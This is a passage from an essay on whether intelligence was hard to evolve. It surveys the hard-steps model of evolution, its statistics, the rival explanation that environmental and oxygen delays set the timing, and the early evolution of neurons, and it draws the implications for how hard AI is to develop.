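Finding ourselves alone raises the probability of a rare algorithm from 20% to 47%. If biologists then proved that suitable bodies are rare, the two cases with common bodies would drop out, and the probability of a rare algorithm would fall back to 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 20%. Statisticians call this explaining away. If biologists made us only 90% sure that suitable bodies are rare, the probability would fall to 25%.

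If suitable bodies are rare, our uniqueness is no longer evidence for a rare algorithm. But rare bodies are not evidence that human thinking is easy to evolve, so the probability of a rare algorithm does not fall below the 20% we started with. Other reasons to believe in a rare algorithm are unaffected. If suitable bodies turn out to be common, the probability rises to 71%.

Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to expect the reverse, which is that most of the clever lineages have manipulators that can use tools, with whales and dolphins as the possible exception. Elephants have trunks, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

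One answer is that a manipulator is only one of the conditions. If there were seven, and each held independently for a third of clever lineages, all seven would hold for only about one in 2,000. But the conditions are not independent. Any animal on land today has air that supports fire, wood to burn and access to ores. Elephants and chimpanzees also live for decades, raise their young slowly and stay in groups, and chimpanzees have hands as well. It is hard to name a bodily or environmental condition that would have stopped both. The body can explain why dolphins and octopuses did not develop technology, but for elephants and apes much of the difference from humans probably lies in how they think or how they learn from one another.

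Even so, these few lineages are weak evidence, because the first technological species may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans are now the dominant tool-users and have caused mass extinctions, including, by their account, those of all the other hominids (our closest extinct relatives). A civilisation would then usually find itself alone even where intelligence evolves easily. If this effect raises the chance of finding no other technological species from 10% to 50% when nothing is rare, our uniqueness raises the probability of a rare algorithm only from 20% to 29%.

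### When the body shapes the mind

The calculation treats body and mind as independent, but they may not be. Baker and colleagues compared 95 living and fossil primate species and found that those with longer thumbs relative to their fingers tend to have larger brains. Most hominins have much longer thumbs than expected for primates with fingers of their length, but once the researchers accounted for brain size, all except *Australopithecus sediba* fitted the pattern of other primates. Relative thumb length was linked to the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, but not to that of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Baker and colleagues conclude that hands and brains evolved together because handling objects skilfully requires a lot of neural control.

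Other conditions may also have affected the brain. Cooked food provides more energy, which arguably helped our ancestors support larger brains. Some biologists think planning became useful only when animals on land could see predators and prey from far away. On this view, dolphins lack human-level minds, not just the means to use them, because they never faced the pressures that would have produced such minds.

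Even then, the algorithm is easy to find if ordinary selection could produce it once the pressure existed. An AI developer can supply that pressure by choosing what to reward. The argument fails if a rare body and a rare algorithm tend to occur together. For instance, a skilled hand may be useless without an improbable change in the brain that controls it. Suppose each hypothesis still has a probability of 20%, but half of the cases with a rare body also have a rare algorithm. Our uniqueness then raises the probability of a rare algorithm to 54%, and proof of a rare body lowers it only to 50%.

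The primate data count somewhat against such a coincidence. Thumb length and brain size are also related among primates outside the human line, so hominins apparently took a shared primate trend further. Thumbs do not seem to have lengthened specifically for tool use, because the 28 living species known to use tools have thumbs no longer than those of other primates. But a correlation across species cannot establish whether hands or brains changed first, and brain size is weak evidence about the algorithms a brain uses.

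## What the timing of evolution says about where the hard steps fall

We can learn little from comparing living animals about steps that all of them share, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. But we have dates for these steps, and the dates are evidence despite the selection effect, because the steps could have come early or late, bunched together or spread out.

Carter's argument starts from how late humans appeared, about 4.4 billion years into a habitable window of roughly 5.5 billion. Shulman and Bostrom explain that we had no prior reason to expect the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of the Sun. The average time that a planet like ours needs to produce intelligence might have been far shorter than the window, far longer, or about the same. If the average were far shorter, we would expect to find ourselves early in the window. An average close to the window's length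 would fit the date, but only by coincidence. If the average were far longer, nearly all planets would fail, but the rare successes would still have to occur within the window. Carter thought this last explanation the most likely, though Mills and colleagues attribute the delay to the environment.

### Why hard steps tend to be evenly spaced

Suppose that a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each billion years, counted from the moment when the previous step is complete. The chance that it has happened by time t is then about λt. With two steps, the second has to wait for the first, and adding up all the moments at which the first might have happened gives λ₁λ₂t² ÷ 2. For n steps the result is:

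chance of finishing by time t ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × t^n ÷ n!

Doubling the available time therefore doubles the chance if there is one hard step, and multiplies it by 32 if there are five.

Among planets that finish within a window of length T, the share that had finished by an earlier time t is the chance of finishing by t divided by the chance of finishing by T. The rates cancel, leaving (t ÷ T)^n. Harder steps make success rarer, but they don't change when the successes happen.

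A hard step is about as likely to happen at one moment as at another. On planets where all n hard steps happen within the available window, their dates are therefore distributed like n moments picked at random from the window and put in order. These dates divide the window, of length T, into n + 1 gaps, counting the time left after the last step, and the average length of each gap is T ÷ (n + 1). Five hard steps in 5.5 billion years would come about 0.9 billion years apart on average, with about 0.9 billion years left at the end.

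Individual gaps can differ a lot from the average. With five steps, any particular gap has a 35% chance of being less than half the average length and a 13% chance of being more than double.

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates the result with a person who has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In those attempts the averages are:

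| Lock | Normal average (hours) | Average when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take roughly their normal time. The fourth and fifth take equally long, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock that takes a million years on average would also take about a quarter of an hour in these attempts.

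Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven particular mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime on average. But a body has about 3 × 10^13 cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. With so many patients, researchers could confirm that the risk rises as a power of age, and they sometimes use that power to estimate the number of mutations. Earth is our only example of a planet where intelligence evolved, so any estimate of the number of hard steps is much less certain.

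### How many steps there were

If Earth's window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion remain, we finished when 80% of it had passed. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's work. The last column of the table gives the probability of finishing right at the 80% mark, relative to its value for five steps.

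| Hard steps | Average time left (Gyr) | Successful planets finishing as early as Earth | Fit relative to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 51% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 33% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion | practically 0 |

Four or five hard steps fit the timing best. One step and twelve steps each fit about half as well, which is only a weak reason to reject either, but the timing rules out a hundred. This matters for AI because it means the human brain did not depend on hundreds of improbable inventions, each building on the last. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that extraordinary luck could not have sped up the evolution of intelligence uniformly over the last few billion years. But the luck could have been concentrated in a few steps, and the dates put no limit on how improbable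 each of those was.

Published counts of hard steps have changed mainly because estimates of how long Earth stays habitable have changed. In 1983, Carter estimated one or two steps, based on the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime of about 10 billion years, of which Earth had used about half. Climate studies later indicated that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot for complex life in only about a billion years. In 2007, Carter shortened the window to about 6 billion years and raised the count to between four and eight. He preferred five, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that Watson's best fit in 2008 was four steps, and that Waltham showed in 2017 that models with up to 12 steps stay within a 95% confidence interval.

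Some counts also use the fossil record. The five later steps on Carter's list, from photosynthesising bacteria to humans, are about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years apart, which he took as support for six steps in all. In 1998 Hanson estimated seven to nine steps by assuming that hard steps typically take about 0.3 billion years. That assumption implies that Earth has only about 0.3 billion years left, much less than the usual estimate. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) finds that the first three steps on a list of seven are much too close together to fit the model, so its best count is below seven.

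The even spacing in such lists is weak evidence for the model. Hanson looked for major innovations that were roughly equally spaced, so his list was bound to fit. Real hard steps should also be spaced fairly irregularly, given the probabilities for individual gaps.

Hanson and colleagues (2021) avoid most of this choice by using only two durations, in a window of 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years left in that window imply 3.9 hard steps, and the roughly 0.4 billion years that Earth took to produce life imply 12.5. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six, but the 12.5 figure is relevant only if the origin of life was a hard step. Even if it was, the two durations hardly conflict, because with four hard steps the first would come within 0.4 billion years on about a quarter of successful planets.

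The most recent revision, Watson's *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), reduces the estimated number of hard steps. Watson argues that some biological inventions took hundreds of millions of years to have their full effect. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis appeared about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and large animals. Later steps that depended on these changes could not happen during the delays, so less time was available for hard steps. Subtracting 1.5 billion years for the delays leaves a window of about 4 billion, and having 1.1 billion years left over implies between two and three hard steps. Watson's fuller calculation also gives two or three.

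### Estimating how long each step should take

These counts are based on the assumption that the steps were hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fix the list of steps and estimate how long each would take on average, without assuming that any was hard.

Their four transitions are the origin of life, complex cells, sex, and human intelligence with language. They chose these because humans needed all four and biologists are very unsure how often each would occur. In their standard case, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence at about the present.

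The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability for every possible waiting time before using the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten. An average wait of between 1 million and 10 million years is as probable at the start as one of between 1 trillion and 10 trillion years. The shortest wait they allow is about five minutes, less time than bacteria take to divide, and the longest is 10^19 years. A distribution uniform in years would have put about 90% of the probability within a factor of ten of the longest wait.

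They then correct for selection by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps happen before the window closes. For example, suppose a single step took one billion years in a window of five billion. If its true average wait were 0.1 billion years, so long a delay would be about 800 times less probable than if the average were one billion. Without the correction, an average of 1,000 billion years would also make the observed date less probable, by a factor of about 370, because the step would hardly ever happen so soon. But only planets where the step happened in time have observers, and correcting for this reduces the factor to less than two, however long the true average is.

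So the dates count heavily against short average waits and hardly at all against long ones. The table gives the resulting probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing every step in time:

| Steps included | Chance above 1%, before using the dates | Chance above 1%, after | Chance above 1 in 10^12, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
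| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is probably extremely rare, provided that it needs similar steps elsewhere.

How rare intelligent life appears to be depends on the longest wait allowed at the start, an admittedly arbitrary limit. The dates fit a wait of a trillion years as well as one of 10^19 years, so the probability for each step's wait remains spread over about ten orders of magnitude. The step is reasonably likely to happen in time only if its wait falls in the shortest one or two. Lowering the limit removes many of the waits that are far too long. In the model with only life and intelligence, a limit of about 6 × 10^13 years raises the 2.6% to 10%. Reaching 50% takes a limit of about 63 billion years, or only 10 billion with all four steps.

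Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such low limits unreasonable when we understand the steps so poorly. But a biologist who thinks language developed through many small improvements, each favoured by selection, already has a reason to set a low limit for that step, and the dates give no reason to raise it. The paper makes a strong case that we can't infer a step was easy just because it happened. Its very small probabilities are less secure, because they come largely from the initial assumption that enormous waits are as plausible as moderate ones.

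Better fossils would seldom change the result. Even if we found evidence of complex cells three billion years ago, average waits could still be more than a trillion years. We would know that the origin of life was not extremely rare if we found that life began within five million years of Earth becoming habitable, or if we found a second, independent origin. If life could have taken anywhere from no time to 900 million years to begin, the dates fit either a common or a rare origin.

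Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a model in which low oxygen delayed evolution. It assumes that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels rose 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until those vertebrates appeared. The last steps then look fast, and short average waits become more probable. But the model still assigns more than 60% probability to cases in which intelligence has less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving.

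A review in Inference objects to the assumption that life elsewhere must repeat our steps. It compares the project to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same shift will happen on other planets. Complex cells, sex and human intelligence each arose only in our own branch of life, and according to the review there is no reason to expect them anywhere else. The objection also matters for AI, because a step that was hard on our path need not be hard on every path to intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if there were a much easier path, most intelligent beings would have evolved along it, so we should expect to find it in our own history. This reply covers only paths open to evolution. A path open only to engineers would not produce evolved observers, so we have no reason to expect to find it in our past.

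The t^n law also applies to planets around other stars. Red dwarfs, the most common type of star, can last for a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, the hard steps would be 10^4 to 10^10 times as likely to be completed there as on a planet with Earth's habitable window, and we would expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes these planets much less habitable. Hanson and colleagues suggest instead that there is a deadline, because expanding civilisations fill the universe before slower planets have time to produce intelligence. If red dwarf planets prove habitable and there is no such deadline, the hard-steps model is probably wrong.

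### What leaves no trace in the dates

An early date doesn't show that a step was easy. The *Inference* review compares evolution to a crow solving a series of puzzles, and infers that life should be common because it began quickly on Earth. But we would also have heard about a crow that failed, whereas the selection effect hides the planets where life never began. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) concludes that life may be harder to start than its early appearance suggests.

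Dates can be more useful for ruling out combinations of candidates. Watson points out that several major transitions on one well-known list happened before the first bacteria, within a short period at the start of Earth's history. Several hard steps would rarely happen so close together. One of these transitions may have been hard, but we can't tell which from the dates.

Even this depends on the steps being permanent. Shulman and Bostrom note that an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that had made a hard step, so evolution would have to make it again. In that case, a planet is more likely to complete the steps if they follow one another quickly, before the next disaster, and Carter's method underestimates the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe, because longer periods also give more opportunities for hard steps. Snyder-Beattie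 and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include such setbacks.

A *try-once step* involves no waiting, because it succeeds or fails for good when evolution first reaches it. Shulman and Bostrom give an example. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but that the first kind to appear takes over every niche and prevents any other kind from evolving. If only one kind in a million could develop into a human-level brain, nearly every planet would be stuck with the wrong one. On the rare planet with the right one, evolution would go on at its normal pace and leave an ordinary fossil record. A count of hard steps based on timing would leave out this step, though finding the right kind of nervous system might be the problem that an AI developer has to solve.

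A step can also be improbable because it needs several features together. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach, and suppose that the available variety of each grows steadily with time. The chance of getting all four then rises as t^4, so this one step counts as four in the total. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a post on Hanson's blog, discusses steps of this kind. They could look like steady progress, with more kinds of hand and brain appearing all the time. But a four-feature step takes about four times as long as an ordinary hard step on successful planets. If human intelligence was such a step, its parts must have been evolving since long before there were apes.

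### Do hard early steps make a hard human step less likely?

Shulman argues that anyone confident that particular early steps in evolution were hard should expect few hard steps shortly before humans evolved. He regards early steps as less relevant to AI design, so this would be good news for AI developers.

The argument is sound when applied to two or more recent hard steps. Suppose there were five hard steps in all and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other four could have fallen at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell within the last 85 million years, roughly the age of the primates, is about 7%. For the six million years since our split from chimpanzees, it is about 0.5%. But for the roughly 560 million years since the first nervous systems, it is 42%, so judging by the dates, a second hard step could easily have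 occurred during the evolution of brains.

If we knew the total number of hard steps, learning that early steps were hard would lower the chance that there was even one near humans. Suppose we knew that exactly five of the seven candidates in the table of dates near the beginning, from the origin of life to human cognition, were hard, but had no idea which. The human step would have a 71% chance of being one of them. If biologists then proved that the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells and sex were all hard, only one hard step would remain among the other three candidates, and the chance would fall to 33%.

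We can estimate the total number of hard steps only roughly from the time Earth has left, though. Suppose instead that those four steps were hard and that animals, nervous systems and human cognition each have an independent 50% chance of being hard. The total could then be anything from four to seven, and all of these fit the remaining time almost equally well. Taking that time into account lowers the probability that human cognition was a hard step from 50% to 49%. If twelve earlier steps were known to be hard and only the human one were in doubt, the probability would fall to 46%, and no number of early hard steps could bring it below 44%. We could learn more from the dates of the earlier steps, but only if we also knew how long the easy steps from the first animals to humans should have taken.

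## Whether the steps were improbable or waited for their environment

The hard-steps model attributes long waits in evolution to small chances of success. In 1983 Carter preferred this explanation partly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why humans should otherwise have arrived so late. Mills and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, reply that geologists can suggest several reasons. In their alternative, there are no hard steps. Each innovation became likely once the planet could support it, and humans arrived late because Earth became fit for them late. They claim that this alternative is justifiable and testable, not that they have falsified the hard-steps model.

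They concede that the dates seem to favour Carter. The five most popular candidates in their survey, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, lie 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. These gaps are a little too even for chance. If five hard steps fell at random, the longest of the four gaps would be at most three times the shortest in about one case in ten, and at most twice the shortest in one case in 35. The evenness probably comes partly from the way people choose candidates.

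### Why an easy step might happen only once

A trait that seems unique may also have evolved in other lineages that then died out. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked for signs of this. He found that supposedly unique innovations were more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, as we would expect if evidence of other origins is lost over time. He also looked at groups of animals that had fairly recently evolved a trait that other groups also evolved, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between 50% and 75% of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish.

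Mills and colleagues illustrate this with chloroplasts, which descend from a bacterium that an ancestor of plants and algae took in more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, although many biologists had thought this kind of event happened only once. We know of three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

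A step may also happen only once because the first lineage to make it keeps others out of the niche. Bacteria evolved two ways of getting energy from light, one based on retinal and the other on chlorophyll. According to modelling that Mills and colleagues cite, one yields more energy per unit of light and the other more per unit of protein. Neither could take over the whole niche, but each kept out newcomers of its own type. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life began without oxygen in the air, and the oxygen that photosynthesis later released would have prevented life from beginning again.

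At least one of these explanations could apply to each candidate. Life may have begun ten times or more, with only one line surviving. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted others that were developing the same ability. Some of the oldest fossils of complex cells may come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea that left no descendants. However, Booth and Doolittle, two biologists who discussed this possibility, called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that our own ancestors drove the others to extinction. Animals are a weaker candidate because at least four other lineages evolved complex bodies, though only animals build theirs from cells that can swallow other cells.

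These examples show that uniqueness is weak evidence of improbability, but not that any of the five steps was likely. We cannot distinguish an extinct lineage that left no trace from one that never existed.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that human intelligence is unique. Crows make tools, wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and a comparative study they quote found "no higher cognitive abilities that are unique to humans in a strict sense", meaning that all such abilities have precursors in other species. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our closest extinct relatives, or even among primates generally, before one species took over the niche. They add that geologists might not recognise the remains of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago.

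This leaves open how difficult the human step was. Even if every ingredient exists in some other animal, combining them may have been improbable. Neanderthals would be good evidence of a second origin only if they had evolved their intelligence separately, but they and modern humans share an ancestor from within the last million years, and that ancestor may already have made the step.

### Windows that opened late

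To explain the dates, Mills and colleagues rely mainly on oxygen:

| Step | Oxygen needed, relative to today's level | When the air contained enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | 0.1% to 1% | disputed |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | 420 to 400 million years ago |

The human figure comes from the highest permanent settlements. By this reckoning the air ruled out complex cells for roughly the first 52% of Earth's history and humans for the first 91%. (Fire needs still more oxygen.)

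Life and photosynthesis came before the rise of oxygen, so other conditions must explain their dates. Life had to wait for oceans and for the end of sterilising impacts, between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago. Possible traces of it date from 3.7 billion years ago. Photosynthesis may have had to wait for cooler water, since some chemical evidence puts the early seas above 70°C, close to the limit for today's photosynthetic bacteria. Many climate models put them at 0 to 40°C instead, in which case a shortage of land or fresh water may have been the obstacle.

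A step can't happen before its environmental requirements are met, but it may happen long afterwards. Complex cells probably appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them. There was enough by 2.2 billion years ago, when the habitable window had 3.3 billion years left, and complex cells were definitely present 0.4 billion years later. If they were the only hard step left, they would appear that soon on about 12% of successful planets, or 23% if one more hard step followed. An easy step that was waiting for oxygen would nearly always happen that soon, so the short gap favours that explanation by a factor of between four and eight.

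It is less clear whether animals had to wait for oxygen. By some estimates, the air had enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. Low oxygen could still have kept early animals small. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells grew considerably with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but much less at 27%. However, the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had beating flagella that could bring in a fresh supply of water. Oxygen levels explain why humans did not evolve before 400 million years ago, but not why they took another 400 million years to appear.

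An environmental delay can also have an improbable cause. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a hard step, everything that needed oxygen had to wait for an improbable event. Mills and colleagues think photosynthesis may have been likely, and that the rise of oxygen was only a matter of time after it. But they allow that the rise itself might have been improbable, and that Earth's mass, composition and orbit could have been rare starting conditions.

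Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but still thinks there were two or three hard steps. He considers photosynthesis a good candidate because it couples two light-capturing systems with a unique catalyst that splits water, and apparently evolved only once. He is less sure about complex cells because they appeared so soon after the rise of oxygen. Carter's original pair of steps also still has supporters. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the possibility that there were no hard steps, but takes the genetic code and symbolic language as its two bottlenecks.

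Telescopes may help decide between these views. Mills and colleagues expect many Earth-like planets to have gone through the same atmospheric stages as Earth, with oxygen-rich air on the older ones and signs of technology on some. Watson thinks astronomers may find planets with air like the early Earth's, but probably none with air like ours. Finding many oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life would be strong evidence against photosynthesis as a hard step, but would not show whether the evolution of brains was one.

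### Four kinds of step

Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias (2025), by distinguishing four kinds of step. Each leaves different evidence on the planets that succeed:

| Kind of step | How it works | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated-try | Evolution keeps searching, with a constant chance of success | A random wait. If the step is hard, the average wait depends on the length of the window and not on the difficulty |
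| Try-once | The step succeeds or fails for good when evolution first reaches it | No wait |
| Delay | Some process has to run for a roughly fixed time | A similar wait on every planet, however long its window |
| Enabling | An outside condition has to change | Nothing until the change, then a quick innovation, often in several lineages |

The kinds of step are hard to tell apart on a single planet, where a long series of easy repeated-try steps can look like a delay. They can also combine. Hanson and colleagues describe a planet whose life dies out unless it evolves a way to stabilise the climate within a billion years. In their formula for the chance of success, this counts as a try-once step, even though the record contains a billion years of history.

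Hanson grants that delays or enabling conditions might explain any one of the steps, but not why the time between major innovations is roughly the same as the time Earth has left. He sees no reason for this coincidence unless several steps were hard. The two explanations can also be combined, as in Watson's version of the model.

The even spacing is weak evidence for hard steps, for the reasons given above, but our arrival near the end of the window is better evidence. Suppose that geology alone fixed the date of our arrival, and that we knew in advance only that the delay would last between 10 million years and the full 5.5 billion. If each factor of ten is equally likely, the chance of arriving as late as we did, with a fifth of the window or less remaining, is 3.5%. With five hard steps it is 67%. If geologists had independent reasons to expect a delay of at least a billion years, the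 3.5% would rise to 13%. The late date thus favours five hard steps over a purely environmental delay by a factor of between 5 and 19. Better knowledge of how fast planets accumulate oxygen could reduce this factor further.

Hanson's other objection is that the sky appears empty. He estimates that civilisations expansive enough for us to see from afar arise about once in a million galaxies, and argues that without hard steps, very improbable try-once steps in our past or future must account for this. Mills and colleagues mention that most people who search for extraterrestrial signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little. Limited searching is a good explanation for missing faint signals, but a weaker one for not seeing civilisations that would rebuild whole galaxies. If Hanson's estimate is right, abandoning hard steps makes it more likely that there is a try-once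 step in our past or future.

### Steps that had to happen quickly

Hard steps can also occur after short waits if the opportunity to make them does not last. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall added two hazards to Carter's model: catastrophes that undo a completed step, and evolutionary dead ends that permanently rule out a step.

A dead end is the simpler case. Let λ be the rate at which a step happens and θ the rate at which evolution falls into the dead end. The step comes first with probability λ ÷ (λ + θ), and when it does, the average wait is 1 ÷ (λ + θ). In one of their examples, λ is 0.001 and θ is 100 per habitable lifetime. The step then succeeds on about one planet in 100,000, but the successes take only 1% of the lifetime on average, or 55 million years on Earth. Without the dead end, a single step with the same λ would succeed on one planet in a thousand and take half the lifetime on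 average, so the dead end makes success a hundred times rarer even though the successes come fifty times sooner.

Catastrophes have a similar effect. In a model with six hard steps, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall let disasters wipe out the first two steps until the third was complete. Five disasters per lifetime barely changed the dates of the steps. With a hundred, the first three steps happened almost together and the other three were evenly spaced, so the history looked as if it had only four hard steps. If early life was fragile until it had made all the major transitions before the first bacteria, then all of those transitions could have been hard, whereas Watson allowed at most one.

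If complex organisms are more vulnerable than simple ones, the steps in successful histories come faster towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest this as a possible reason why so much happened in the last 500 million years, including larger brains within the last 10 million and language within the last million. This possibility also weakens the earlier calculation that a second hard step since our split from chimpanzees had only about a 0.5% chance, because that calculation assumed completed steps were permanent.

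How much it weakens the calculation depends on the rate of disasters. A hundred per lifetime means one every 55 million years, and each would have to destroy every organism that had made the step. No known mass extinction wiped out all animals or all land vertebrates, though we would be unlikely to find ourselves on a planet where one had done so recently. A trait found in only one species with a small population is much easier to lose, because only that species has to die out. The effect is therefore most plausible for the most recent steps, which are also the most relevant to AI.

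Some astronomers have proposed that catastrophes caused the whole delay and that no step was hard. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this by modeling five easy steps, which 97% of planets would complete without catastrophes, and then adding frequent catastrophes that became rarer over time, as gamma-ray bursts in our galaxy may have done. In this model, steps that the catastrophes could not undo happened early. But complex cells arose in the sea, where such bursts do less damage, and still took more than a billion years. The fossil record also shows no series of large-brained animals that catastrophes cut short. These findings count against catastrophes as the sole cause, but not against slow oxygenation. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall acknowledge slow oxygenation as a limitation of their model.

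### What the dates can miss about minds

If oxygen, temperature or nutrients caused the long waits, we can't infer from them how hard it is to design a mind, and Carter's reason for thinking intelligence improbable also fails. This doesn't show that intelligence is easy, because Mills and colleagues assume rather than demonstrate that brains like ours become likely once the environment allows them.

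The time since the environment became suitable is more informative. Suppose no animal could have had a human way of life until 400 million years ago. With 1.1 billion years still to come, the window for the steps after that date is 1.5 billion years long, and humans evolved within the first 0.4 billion. If one hard step remained when the window opened, 27% of successful planets would finish this early. The share falls to 7% with two hard steps and 2% with three. Shulman and Bostrom note more generally that built-in delays tighten the limit on the number of hard steps. A late environmental window is mildly good news for AI developers, because it makes a series of improbable inventions in the brains of land animals less likely.

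But this reasoning counts only steps that involve waiting, so it would miss the try-once step in Shulman and Bostrom's example. In that example, the first nervous system to evolve fills every niche, and on most planets it can't evolve into a human-level brain. On the rare planet where it can, the dates of evolutionary steps look the same as they would if every kind of nervous system could, so the dates don't favor either case.

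If nervous systems of any kind are hard to evolve, the first one takes a long time to appear, and Carter's method counts the step as usual. The method misses the step only when the first nervous system evolves easily but its design is rarely suitable.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall discuss a similar possibility for the genetic code. Codes with a different number of letters, or with shorter or longer "words", may have been easier to form from the chemicals available, but might have slowed later evolution or limited how complex organisms could become. Such a code could have become dominant on most planets. The idea is speculative, and a lucky genetic code would not matter to someone programming an AI, though a lucky nervous system would.

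Clever animals do not rule this out, because octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited their nervous systems from an ancestor they share with us. In his lecture slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for why intelligence evolved so readily from that ancestor. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from there. There may be a hard step between animals like these and humans. Or the ancestor's brain may have had an architecture that was unusually easy to extend, which would explain the octopus's intelligence as well as ours. We would see such an architecture in our own history however rare it was elsewhere.

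Engineers might also settle on a design that works well at first but cannot be extended. Shulman and Bostrom allow for this but think that people are better than evolution at escaping a local optimum.

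## Neurons, learning and early brains

Most of the human nervous system is much older than humans. Neurons, the cells that carry its signals, existed by 560 million years ago. Brains, flexible learning and large learning organs such as the mammalian cortex came later. These features process information, unlike mitochondria, and a thinking machine has to do something similar. If one of them was a hard step, engineers may need something that evolved only by luck.

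### What the first neurons did

Inputs from other cells change the voltage across a neuron's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends an electrical pulse along a fibre, and at the far end the pulse usually releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. The junction between the two cells is a synapse, and animals learn largely by making synapses stronger or weaker. The standard simplified model of a neuron adds up its inputs x, each multiplied by the strength w of its synapse:

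the neuron fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > threshold

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both synapses have strength 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron fires only if both inputs are active, while with a threshold of 0.5, either is enough. A synapse with negative strength lets one cell silence another. Networks of such units can therefore carry out any logical operation, and the artificial neural networks behind most current AI use nearly the same kind of unit.

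The earliest neurons probably did simpler work. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) describes them as a fast way to coordinate a many-celled body. Jellyfish and sea anemones do this with nerve nets, whose neurons are scattered through the body. According to Jokura and Jékely's *Revisiting nerve nets* (2026), when the small jellyfish *Clytia* handles food, neurons in one part of its bell become active together and fold the nearby edge inwards. Destroying these neurons stopped the folding. A model in which each neuron excites only its close neighbours reproduced the activity, so this behaviour needs no central controller.

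Evolution could have built up to such a net gradually. The ion channels and synaptic proteins that neurons use are older than neurons, according to *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* (2022). Some relatives of jellyfish conduct electrical signals through sheets of skin cells. In simulations that Jokura and Jékely report, even short extensions growing from cells in random directions helped waves of contraction spread across a larger body. In another theory, cells that already released chemical signals grew extensions that delivered the chemicals over a wider area. In either case the intermediate stages would have been useful, which suggests that neurons didn't need many parts to come together at once. But biologists worked out these stages knowing the result, so we can't infer from them how often evolution would complete the sequence.

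### Whether neurons arose once or twice

A second, independent origin of neurons would be better evidence that they evolve easily, because our existence requires only one. Sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat animals without muscles) have no neurons. The neurons of jellyfish and their relatives almost certainly share an origin with ours. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of hair-like cilia, may have evolved neurons independently.

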